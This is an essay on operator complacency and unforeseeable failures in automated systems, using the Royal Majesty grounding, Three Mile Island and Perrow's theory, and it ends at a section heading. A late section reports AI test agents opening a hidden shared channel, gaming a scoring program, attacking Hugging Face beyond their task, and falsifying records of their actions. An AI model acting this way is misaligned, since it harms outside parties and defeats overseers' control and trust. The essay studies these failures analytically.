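# Complacency and unforeseen failures in complex automated systems

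## The operator who cannot follow the system

An automated system is a machine or program that takes decisions or actions a person would otherwise take, such as an autopilot, a reactor shutdown system or a trading program. Most still have an operator, who is responsible for watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. That job is hard because failures become more difficult to predict as systems grow more complex, and because people tend to watch a system less closely the longer it runs well. An operator may therefore be late to notice a failure that nobody planned for, and have little idea what the system has been doing. Psychologists and engineers were already writing about this problem in process plants and aircraft around 1980. A later, well-documented case involved a cruise ship.

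### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather and a calm sea, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took part in the inquiry. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage almost minute by minute.

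The ship had an integrated bridge system, which let one officer navigate from a central console. Its autopilot, built by the German firm STN Atlas, steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. It relied on position data, which the crew had set it to take from a Raytheon GPS receiver. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position using signals from radio stations on land. The officers treated it as a backup.

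The navigator tested all this equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. About 52 minutes after the ship left, the cable to the GPS antenna pulled away from its connector. The cable lay exposed on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. Investigators never found out whether a person had kicked it, tripped over it or weakened it during maintenance.

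Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This left out much of the sideways push of wind and sea. The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's, and showed the letters DR and SOL on its small screen. It also marked its outgoing position data as invalid and closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had never connected one.

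The autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions because its software did not check the validity mark. The NTSB traced this to different assumptions by two sets of engineers. Raytheon's engineers expected any device receiving the data to check the mark. STN Atlas's engineers expected a unit identified as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions, and to send blank fields or stop sending when it had none. The industry's data standard included no agreed way to indicate that a receiver of this kind was dead reckoning.

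The remaining safeguard was a loud alarm that would sound if the autopilot, which continuously made its own dead-reckoning estimate, found that it differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who retell the accident from the crew's side in *On Your Watch*, report that the autopilot also regularly refreshed its estimate with the GPS position, so the backup relied on the source it was meant to check.

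An east-northeasterly wind then pushed the ship off its track. It drifted seventeen miles over roughly 34 hours, or about half a knot, far too slowly for anyone on board to feel. The radar display, which overlaid the planned route on a map, showed the ship on course throughout.

Several things could still have revealed the error. The master required the officers to plot a position on the paper chart every hour, and they did, but they copied it from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, since by then the ship must have been more than ten miles off its track and the Loran-C showed no sign of a fault. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

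At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but did not mention that he had never seen it. His relief, the second officer, failed to find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light to him, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three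 metres.

### Why the officers missed it

A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong. The NTSB called this one a "silent" failure mode with a single point of origin, because one connection broke and the console gave no sign of it. The agency thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which designers ask what would follow if each part of a system failed, would probably have exposed the weakness. That is plausible for the unread validity mark and for the alarm that compared one calculation with another of the same kind, but much less so for a wreck buoy that turned up at the right time and bearing. Lützhöft and Dekker reject the "single-point" label because they hold that accidents need several factors, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow had firmly denied a decade earlier that anyone could list such combinations beforehand.

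Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its risk of failure warrants, so that the operator misses failures. The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have led the officers to believe that the old practice of using two independent sources was no longer necessary. It also thought they had come to rely on the position alarm instead of the status letters on the receiver, a reversal of primary and backup indicators that Wiener and Curry had described in aviation in 1980. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in overseeing it, and had suggested automating the supervision too at the next stage of development.

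Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The second officer's watch is close to a pure case. The buoy was missing, the lights were wrong and the water ahead had changed colour, but he relied on the map on the screen, which showed the ship in its lane. The agency described the officers as "sailing the map display".

The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's ability to notice rare events. Four-hour watches with little to do except confirm that everything is normal make it more likely. It is uncertain how much this mattered on the Royal Majesty, because the officers did not have the letters DR and SOL in front of them. The receiver that displayed them stood in the chart room behind the console. Lützhöft and Dekker describe it as sitting behind a curtain, with status letters about one-sixth the size of the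 position digits. On their account, the officers who went to the receiver were paying attention and read the position they had come for. The two researchers argue that data investigators can later show to have been available may not have been observable to a person with a particular task and particular expectations.

They also accuse the NTSB of citing research on how automation shapes behaviour, then blaming the crew's lack of professionalism. The charge fits the agency's remarks on watchkeeping better than its finding on probable cause, which names poor training and poor design of the bridge system alongside the officers' overreliance on automation. A small, easily misread screen does not explain why an officer reported a buoy he had not seen. Still, the two accounts are compatible for most of the 34 hours, because the officers watched too little and could not have detected their error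 from the information they did check.

### Bainbridge's argument

Twelve years before the grounding, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why designers should expect this sort of trouble. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where computers were taking over the control of temperatures, flows and pressures. It criticises the usual division of labour, in which the machine runs the process and a person deals with anything abnormal.

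She begins with designers, who may regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for carrying them out. Most involve monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

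Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, says that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare abnormalities, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. She says operators won't do that well either if the system has behaved acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by requiring a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart were a log of this kind, with the added problem that all the numbers came from the instrument that needed checking.

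The operator has been given what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", and this is a bigger problem than boredom. The owner of a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the designers can specify the decisions completely, a computer will make them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. Bainbridge concludes that the operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in more general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

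Bainbridge's argument is strongest where checking a decision takes as much work as making it. An operator can do better when the result is easy to verify however it was produced, as a ship's position is. No officer on the Royal Majesty could have recomputed the autopilot's steering corrections as they happened, but any of them could have read the Loran-C or looked for the buoy, so the argument does not excuse the crew. It implies that outside checks like these are about the only real ones an operator has, and the watch officers had largely stopped making them.

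Taking over is harder still because operators' abilities decay while the machine works. According to Bainbridge, operators first lose the finer parts of physical skill, the timing and size of each adjustment. Studies had shown that experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly, with a minimum of actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge in the first place by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

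Operators can also lose track of a process's current state, and this takes hours rather than months. A person controlling a process keeps a mental picture of its present state, built from readings, predictions and past decisions. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to step in suddenly does not have it, and must either act on minimal information or spend time working out what is happening. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual.

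Automatic control can also delay the operator's discovery of a fault. It compensates for the fault as it develops, which hides the trend until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The Royal Majesty's receiver did nearly the opposite when it lost its signal, displaying a smooth and believable estimate in digits of the same size and format as before.

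Training helps less than one would hope. Simulators can maintain manual skills and give operators practice with rare events, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operators can learn general strategies for diagnosis. Written procedures will not cover every case, and Bainbridge finds it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant to supply intelligence. The last irony she describes is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Owners have a reason to resist that conclusion, because they often automate partly to save money on operators.

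### Trusting the system or slowing it down

If the operator cannot check decisions as the system makes them, either the operator can trust the system or the designer can slow it until a person can follow it. Trusting the system means letting its decisions stand and judging it by whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge states only the second course explicitly. She writes that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find the first one they disagree with. A program that paused for an hour after each decision would still fail this requirement if no operator understood its method.

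She does not recommend that operators trust the system, but they have no other choice when nobody provides an alternative. Trust preserves the speed and precision for which the owner bought the system, but the operator learns of a bad decision from its consequences. That is tolerable when the consequences appear early and someone can reverse them. On the Royal Majesty, they appeared after a day and a half, when the ship ran aground on a shoal.

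Slowing the system reduces efficiency and may also worsen performance. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Her source was a talk at a 1980 symposium, so this is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since a machine saves no labour if a person reworks every decision.

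Designers can also slow a system only at chosen moments. An approval gate stops the system until a person allows the next action. The Royal Majesty could have used one, and it would have added only a few seconds to a 41-hour voyage. The NTSB noted that the ship's receiver changed mode without requiring anyone to accept the change, and judged that an alarm that sounded until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda.

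The same ship shows that requiring a person to acknowledge an alarm is a safeguard only if that person knows what acknowledging it will do. During earlier, brief losses of GPS quality, the position alarm usually sounded and the officers had to acknowledge it. If they did so before changing the steering mode, the autopilot accepted the faulty position. Nobody had taught them this, and they discovered it by trial and error.

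Some processes will not wait for a person at all. For these, Bainbridge grades the response by how much time a failure allows:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- Where the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable.
- Where there is less time than that, operators may be able to gain some with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This takes frequent work on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding of the system to be sure that the practice covers every category of failure.
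- Where a failure runs its course within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the designer must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The last rule is the strictest in the paper. It chooses trust over slowing, under a condition, though people can easily misread it as a way around that choice. The automatic response is itself an automated system that acts too fast for anyone to check, so whoever calls it reliable must have grounds for saying so before the failure happens. That requires knowing in advance what kinds of failure it will have to handle. Engineers may have such grounds for a well-understood hazard, such as a pressure that must not exceed a limit. It is much less clear that they have them for failures that arise from combinations nobody has thought of.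 In those cases the rule's final clause, the instruction not to build, matters most.

### Complacency in complexity

The officers of the Royal Majesty could have checked the ship's position with a second receiver, a depth sounder or a look out of the window. In many systems, the operator has no such means of checking. When a system is too complex to follow but has worked so far, people can come to rely on it more, treating its record as a substitute for understanding what it is doing. The phrase "complacency in complexity" describes this growing reliance.

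Better alarms or stricter routines may help with ordinary complacency, where the operator has stopped looking, but an operator who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one gains little by looking harder. That operator can judge the system only by its track record. A system that has run for years without trouble deserves more confidence than one that has not, but its record covers only the conditions it has met and the failures that somebody noticed.

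The GPS record on the Royal Majesty shows how such evidence can mislead. The officers had seen the receiver lose its satellites before. On those occasions the radar map jumped about, the position alarm usually went off, and the trouble passed within minutes. These episodes strengthened their confidence in the alarm, and they could reasonably conclude that they would notice bad GPS data. The parted cable caused a different kind of failure, which was complete and lasting and did not make the map jump. The position alarm could not detect it, and the NTSB thought the officers probably did not know this. The makers had incomplete information too. STN Atlas told the investigators that during construction it had heard that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nothing about the receiver falling back on dead reckoning.

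AI agents put many more people in this position. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no instruction between steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who oversee them. Agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and users are often trying to do their own work at the same time. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. One of those findings is that experienced developers treat an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This closely matches the retreat Bainbridge described, from checking decisions to judging whether they look acceptable.

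Designers of these products commonly slow the system down with approval gates. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which they call "approval fatigue". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with increasingly autonomous agents, starts from the same worry, that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgement. When that happens, the operator is trusting the system even though it still stops for approval at every gate.

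## The view that complex systems fail in ways nobody can list

Charles Perrow based his argument that people cannot foresee every failure on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, then argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that it was not preventable and that more like it would happen even in the best plants.

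Perrow used the term "normal accident" for one in which several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Although such accidents are rare, he called them normal because they arise from the character of the system itself. Care and money can therefore make them less likely but can't rule them out. The damage is also out of proportion to the separate failures, which Perrow illustrated by saying that minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand.

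Owners prefer what Perrow calls a discrete accident, in which one part breaks or one person makes a mistake, and someone can fix the fault and carry on. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor at Three Mile Island, gave this kind of explanation two months after the accident, saying that one valve had failed and that the operators had then not followed the correct procedure.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

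In the 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" interchangeably. He later distinguished them, and his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) gives a checklist for each.

Charles Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for systems whose parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It tends to arise where parts sit close together, one component serves several others, the system has feedback loops, or operators must infer the state of the process from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, because trouble in the first stage can spread to the second. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

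A system is tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that operators have no room to intervene. They cannot delay the process or change the order of its steps, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designer built in. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, someone else can take the class, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

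Perrow placed technologies on a chart with these two dimensions. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, welfare agencies |

The argument about the top right cell starts from the premise that equipment, procedures, supplies and operators all fail now and then. In a complex system, some of these small failures will eventually combine in a way that no designer or training course covered, and safeguards built for expected failures may not stop them. The operators see readings that make no sense to them. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening.

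A system with only one of the two properties is easier to manage. In a complex but loosely coupled system, people have time to work out an unexpected interaction. In a tightly coupled linear system, they can understand the failure, though they may be unable to stop it. A dam failure can kill thousands, but Perrow classes it as a component failure, which better engineering or inspection could have prevented.

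Systems with both properties also need contradictory kinds of control. Operators on the spot need to decide how to handle strange interactions, since they are the only ones likely to understand them. But fast, rigid processes need central control, because only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both and found no clear solution short of massive redesign.

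### Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to two steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, regulates the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The probable cause was water leaking into the air lines that controlled a set of filters, which had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did so seconds later. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, draining cooling water from the reactor.

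Emergency pumps started to feed the steam generators, but a closed valve blocked each of the two lines, and the generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Nobody opened the valves for eight minutes. Perrow says staff forgot to reopen them after a routine test, which is likely, though investigators never confirmed it. He calls this the most blatant operator error at the plant and the one that training could do least about. Operators testified that with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two out of position for no good reason. The eight-minute delay did not change the outcome much, but it distracted the operators from the water they were losing elsewhere.

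The operators at Three Mile Island thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the control panel indicated that it had. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in 1979 that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The utility had added this light after the same valve failed once before. The high temperature of the drain pipe below the valve could have alerted the operators to the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and they were used to high readings there.

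Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps started automatically, forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators cut this to less than 100. According to the Commission, the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. In their experience, that had always meant the system had plenty of water. But water in the core was turning to steam, which was pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose their usual control over the pressure. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off. The computer that printed them fell an hour and a half behind and at one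 point jammed.

The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion in his book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". Each failure had a standard response, and he thought the staff would easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

Perrow's defence of the operators is convincing for the first few minutes but less so for the next two hours, when water was collecting on the floor of the reactor building and the pressure inside was rising, both of which suggested a leak. One supervisor testified that the crew knew they were facing something different but based each decision on something they already knew. Perrow himself credits someone who arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest of the core. Someone who had not already settled on an explanation could apparently understand the situation.

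### The number of combinations

The nuclear industry trained its operators for accidents with one main cause. Perrow thought the industry had an unfortunate but good reason for this, since the number of possible accidents with several causes is nearly limitless.

A system of 100 components contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that could fail together, and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. A plant with 1,000 valves has more than 166 million triples among the valves alone. If each of the 100 components is either on or off, the system has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible states. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

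A combination of faults that nobody has seen before can be an ordinary event, even though each possible combination is extremely rare. Suppose that each of the 100 components is out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that three particular components are out of order together is one in a million, but the chance that at least three of the 100 are out of order at the same moment is about 8 per cent.

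These counts overstate the problem for many systems. An assembly line with 100 stations has as many pairs as a reactor with 100 parts, but nearly all of the assembly line's pairs are harmless. Linear designs stay manageable because an engineer who can show that one part cannot affect another can rule out every combination that depends on that link. The counts support Perrow's argument where nobody can say with confidence which parts affect which. Even then, different combinations may lead to the same dangerous condition, such as a core without enough water, and a designer may be able to guard against that condition without knowing every combination that causes it.

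### Safeguards that add to the problem

Adding one safety device to a system of 100 components creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples, and doubles the number of on-off states. Most of these combinations will not matter, but Perrow gives several examples from Three Mile Island that did. The indicator light that misled the operators was an added safeguard. The backup system for cooling the reactor leaked so badly that a supervisor did not trust it, which contributed to his decision to vent radioactive gas. When someone proposed an instrument to measure the water level in the core, a Babcock & Wilcox official hesitated because it would make other problems worse.

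In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that standard precautions can create new categories of accident by making the system more complex. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. This doesn't show safeguards do more harm than good overall. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked, and the emergency pumps would have saved the core if operators had let them run. A backup that prevents frequent failures may be worth having even if it introduces a rare new one.

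Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago who studied patient safety, describes the same trade-off in *How Complex Systems Fail*. New technology often removes small, frequent failures that people understand well, but makes possible rare, large ones that are hard to foresee. Several more changes may follow before an accident happens, which makes it hard to tell which change contributed to it. Remedies introduced after an accident usually increase the system's coupling and complexity, and they target a sequence of events that was already very unlikely to recur.

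Cook's essay gives little evidence for its 18 short propositions, but one of them adds something important to Perrow. Cook writes that complex systems always run in a degraded state. They contain many flaws, each too small to cause an accident alone, and they keep working because they have backups and because people work around the flaws. Three Mile Island fits this well. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Under the plant's procedures, staff were supposed to close a backup valve if the drain pipe rose above a certain temperature. The pipe had long been hotter than that, and they had left the valve open.

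Cook's point is another reason to be wary of a good record, since a system can run for years with many things wrong.

Cook gives operators a larger role than Perrow does. Perrow wrote in 1981 that operator intervention in a normal accident is often irrelevant. Cook holds that practitioners block most of the failures that get past the technical defences, but can do so only if they regularly encounter failure and know where the system's limits are. On his view, automation that rarely fails deprives its operators of the experience they need. Bainbridge had a similar concern about their manual skills.

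### Why accidents look foreseeable afterwards

Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident found plenty of earlier warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the emergency water for the same mistaken reason. No damage followed because the plant was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that core damage would have been quite possible at full power. His colleagues spent months trying to get a warning sent to other plants. One of them asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, but the answer was too vague for him to understand. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also described how it would unfold.

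Perrow argues that these warning signs stand out only because of what happened later. Utilities were sending the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. The manager who held up the warning said it had been a low priority, and Perrow believes him. Experts inside the company also disagreed about the advice, because some feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. After the accident the company sent out new instructions, but within months these proved dangerous at another plant and had to be changed back towards the old ones.

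The same distortion affects judgements of operators. Perrow uses the term "retrospective errors" for decisions that become errors only once people know the outcome. Operators who break a rule and succeed get no credit, because nobody investigates an uneventful shift. Cook warns that signals look more conspicuous to investigators than they did at the time, and Lützhöft and Dekker make a similar point about the Royal Majesty. After an accident, people also see a decision that was a gamble as a blunder.

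Nobody picked the right memo out of the pile because its importance was clear only in hindsight. But at least two engineers had imagined the accident in some detail, so Perrow is wrong to call it unimaginable. The President's Commission also pointed to a 1974 study of reactor safety. Based on that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this one within the 400 reactor-years it had already run. Perrow's main example therefore supports the weaker claim that people could foresee this type of accident but could not tell which of several thousand known problems would be the next to matter, or which small faults would accompany it.

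### From reactors to AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He argued that many AI systems are opaque even to their makers, and that they often act faster than a reactor does, especially in financial markets, cyberspace and war. Errors would be hard to detect and harder to stop in time, and human supervision might not help. Monitoring software and automatic fail-safes would add parts that can fail without anyone noticing. He also doubted that operators could learn from near misses as they do in other industries, because it may be unclear what an AI near miss looks like.

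Maas thought accidents were less likely where people slow the effects of a system's output. For example, a court that uses a biased algorithm in sentencing still moves slowly enough that someone has time to notice the error. His paper reasons by analogy and does not examine an AI accident in detail, so it makes a stronger case for vigilance than for the claim that accidents are inevitable.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, were more specific about where AI belonged on Perrow's chart. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch an error before it spread. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks, so complexity is high. Coupling was still loose, because few systems linked one model to another, but they expected it to tighten. They added two properties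 to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI is easily available, so far more people can run it than can run a reactor, and it is incomplete, meaning that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fails on unfamiliar inputs.

They also wrote that AI systems could not yet take on, on their own, tasks they had not been designed for. That was a reasonable claim in January 2023, but it was no longer true by the summer of 2026.

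### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

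OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation. Some found traces of others in a service they all used to install software, and turned the service into a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, and some risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Most of this effort went into fooling the program that scored the exercises. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal answers. Many had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task.

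Several small faults came together here, much as they had at Three Mile Island:

- The shared service did its job of delivering software, but its makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating.
- Some exercises were impossible, which the people who wrote them had not intended, and the agents that received these were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.
- The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, and as far as the investigators know it would have worked. The agents kept going because of a safeguard that did not exist.

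One of the investigators titled an essay on the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the incident a major warning shot. The surprise of someone who studies such agents for a living is good evidence that people did not expect the attack, but weaker evidence that they could not have expected it. An engineer who checked whether the shared service kept agents apart might have found the gap in an afternoon. There had also been earlier incidents during training, which the investigation did not cover.

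The incident is a poor example of tight coupling. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack began on the 11th, so a person could have stopped the agents at any point in more than two days. The speed and volume of the agents' activity may have made it hard to notice, but there was time to respond, unlike in a reactor that boils dry in minutes.

The agents also differ from anything in Perrow's examples because they look for ways around barriers. At a plant, chance determines which faults coincide, and most dangerous combinations never occur. Here, more than a thousand agents were trying one approach after another and sharing what worked. Such a search can find combinations that would otherwise have taken decades to occur, which makes the counting problem worse for the people who have to guard against them.

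The investigators had trouble following the events even afterwards. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed some of the communication. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators could not check OpenAI's own account, which came out on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

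### Can anything count against the theory?

Perrow says that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, but he doesn't say when they will happen. An accident therefore seems to support his claim, and a system without one may not have run for long enough to test it. In 1981 he did forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but the forecast is hard to judge because the count depends so much on what qualifies as a near accident.

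Admirers have made the theory look even harder to refute by applying it to disasters that Perrow himself excludes. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez had confirmed Perrow's theory perfectly. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that Chernobyl unfolded very much as he had outlined. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow denies that any of these four was a system accident, his other name for a normal accident. In the purest kind of system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong, whereas people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four of these cases.

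So he does rule things out, which partly answers the objection, but this leaves him with few cases. The worst industrial disasters of the 1980s count as ordinary component failures, and the main example with catastrophic potential is Three Mile Island, where by his own account people at every level of the company did not appear to try very hard to prevent accidents. He says catastrophes are rare because they need many conditions at once, such as the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and no warning. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

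Another objection is that people tend to call a system complex after it has failed in a surprising way. Perrow replies that his chart and checklists can be applied in advance, and he cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that did this for petrochemical plants and supported his view. Some features on the complexity checklist, such as parts that sit close together, are easy to inspect. "Limited understanding" is harder to judge in advance, because people often learn from an accident that their understanding was limited.

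Perrow complains that investigators blame an accident on the conditions they find afterward, and never look at plants that had the same conditions but no accident. The same complaint applies to much of the evidence for his theory, because anyone who searches a large plant's records after an accident will find small faults that interacted. To show that complexity and coupling cause accidents, researchers would have to compare many plants, including ones that had no accidents.

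Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the date would set off failures around the world. Plenty of failures occurred, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow conceded that the world was evidently less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He limited the theory to single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. He also accepted that almost all systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so over time, and that nuclear plants might too.

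### Abandoning, restricting or decoupling

Trying harder to prevent each failure will not be enough if nobody can list the failures, so Perrow looked instead at how much harm a system could do. He thought society should abandon, sharply cut back or redesign any system in which a single accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas.

In 1981 he wanted to do without nuclear power, which then supplied about 12 per cent of American electricity, and he argued that idle non-nuclear plants could replace it. Twenty years later his proposals were more varied. He wanted owners to pay the full cost of accidents, plants to be smaller and further from cities, and designers to separate things that don't need to be together, such as pools of spent fuel and the reactors they sit on top of. Each of these measures limits the damage from accidents that nobody has foreseen, so none of them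 requires a list of possible failures.

Bianchi and colleagues rule out abandoning AI because too many economic hopes depend on it. This is more a political judgement than an answer to Perrow, who heard similar arguments about nuclear power. They prefer to keep coupling low. For example, they suggest that a car that takes spoken commands show a confirmation screen before it carries out an operation. In Perrow's terms, this approval gate adds slack to a process that would otherwise have none.

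Slack helps an operator who can use the time to find out what is wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to stop the leak by closing one backup valve, but they spent that time on the wrong problem. A screen asking them to confirm that they wanted to cut the emergency water would have made little difference, because cutting it was the right response to the readings they trusted.

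## The view that hazards can be controlled without listing every failure

Perrow's argument about combinations shows that nobody can examine every way the faults in a large plant might coincide. Many safety engineers accept this but still think designers can control the hazards, because a safeguard doesn't always have to be designed for a particular cause. The safety valve on a pressure cooker releases steam whether the thermostat has failed or the cook has fallen asleep. The older engineering methods, however, start from failures, and their users hope that an orderly search will find the ones that matter.

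### Failure modes and fault trees

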